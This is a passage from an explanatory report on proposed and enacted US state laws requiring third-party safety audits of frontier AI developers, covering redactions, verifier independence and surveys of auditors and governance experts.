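The developer also controls what others can read. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, redacted to protect such things as trade secrets and cybersecurity. The act requires the developer to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and lets it keep the redactions when they ask for access. Officials might therefore have to decide whether a redaction is proper without seeing the redacted text. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes more access than the act guarantees when it states that both offices will receive the audit report.

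A New York State Assembly (2026) bill, which Assembly Member Wright requested in July, would fix several of these weaknesses by adding a yearly outside check to the RAISE Act. The verifier would examine whether the developer's redactions were justified and whether its public statements contradicted the verifier's findings. METR made a similar check on Anthropic's public claim about how much AI speeds up its research. Under the bill, the verifier itself would publish the summary, and the attorney general could inspect the full report. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers. However, the developer would still choose and pay the verifier, and the bill remains a proposal.

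### California's proposal to put evaluators inside companies

On 7 December 2026, California legislators proposed AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would go beyond yearly audits by placing third-party auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that added audits to SB 53 in 2025, though the final text of SB 53 did not include them.

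Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarizes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". AB 1 would lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, matching the EU's. By Epoch AI's May count, that would raise the number of models above the threshold from three to about eighteen, although a revenue test could exclude some of their developers. The bill would also treat AI that automates its own improvement as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports it and expects legislators to fix some technical problems.

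If the bill passes, a developer could no longer end all outside evaluation by letting a pilot expire. The evaluators' independence would still depend on terms such as who pays them and what they may publish, as it does under the voluntary agreements.

AB 1 has better political support than most such bills, with the speaker of the Assembly as a co-author and the state's attorney general as a sponsor. But lawmakers dropped SB 53's audit clause amid industry opposition, even though it had passed its committee with no votes against. According to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the new session only starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. On the usual California timetable, a bill that passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, around the time of the first audits in Illinois.

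### What auditors and experts think

Surveys can show whether people in the field want compulsory audits, but not whether they work. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) reported the first broad survey of AI auditors. They listed 438 people and 189 organizations that did algorithmic audits or closely related work, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey, and interviewed ten leaders in the field.

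Hardly any respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient. The study recommended compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, publication of the main findings, and possibly accreditation for auditors. Local Law 144 followed only part of the first recommendation, because it requires an audit but sets no standard to pass. California's registry and the New York bill are later attempts at accreditation.

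The respondents had chosen both to work on audits and to answer the survey, and many would gain business from a law that required audits. People who had tried auditing and decided it was useless would probably not be on the list. The results therefore describe what auditors wanted in 2022 and can't be read as the opinion of companies or the public.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed a smaller and more senior group in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. They invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, and 98 percent somewhat or strongly agreed that developers should commission third-party audits of their models before deploying them.

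With 51 respondents, 98 percent means that all but one agreed. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, the result would still be a majority of those invited:

50 / 92 ≈ 54 percent

So non-response can't explain the result. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and we can't calculate how a different set of experts would have answered. The statement was also easy to agree with because it left out the questions people now argue about, such as who pays the auditor and whether the company can redact the report.

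Respondents from AI companies agreed with the 50 statements slightly more, on average, than those from universities or civil society. Two years later, industry opposition helped remove compulsory audits from the bills in California and New York. The survey result is compatible with that opposition, because the staff who answer a safety survey aren't the ones who lobby legislators, and a company can favor audits while opposing a law that requires it to buy one.

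According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for 2025 found that only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks, such as help with bioterrorism. CSIS also cites a tracker of the voluntary safety commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The tracker gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Both projects depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a developer that tests thoroughly in private could get the same low grade as one that doesn't test at all.
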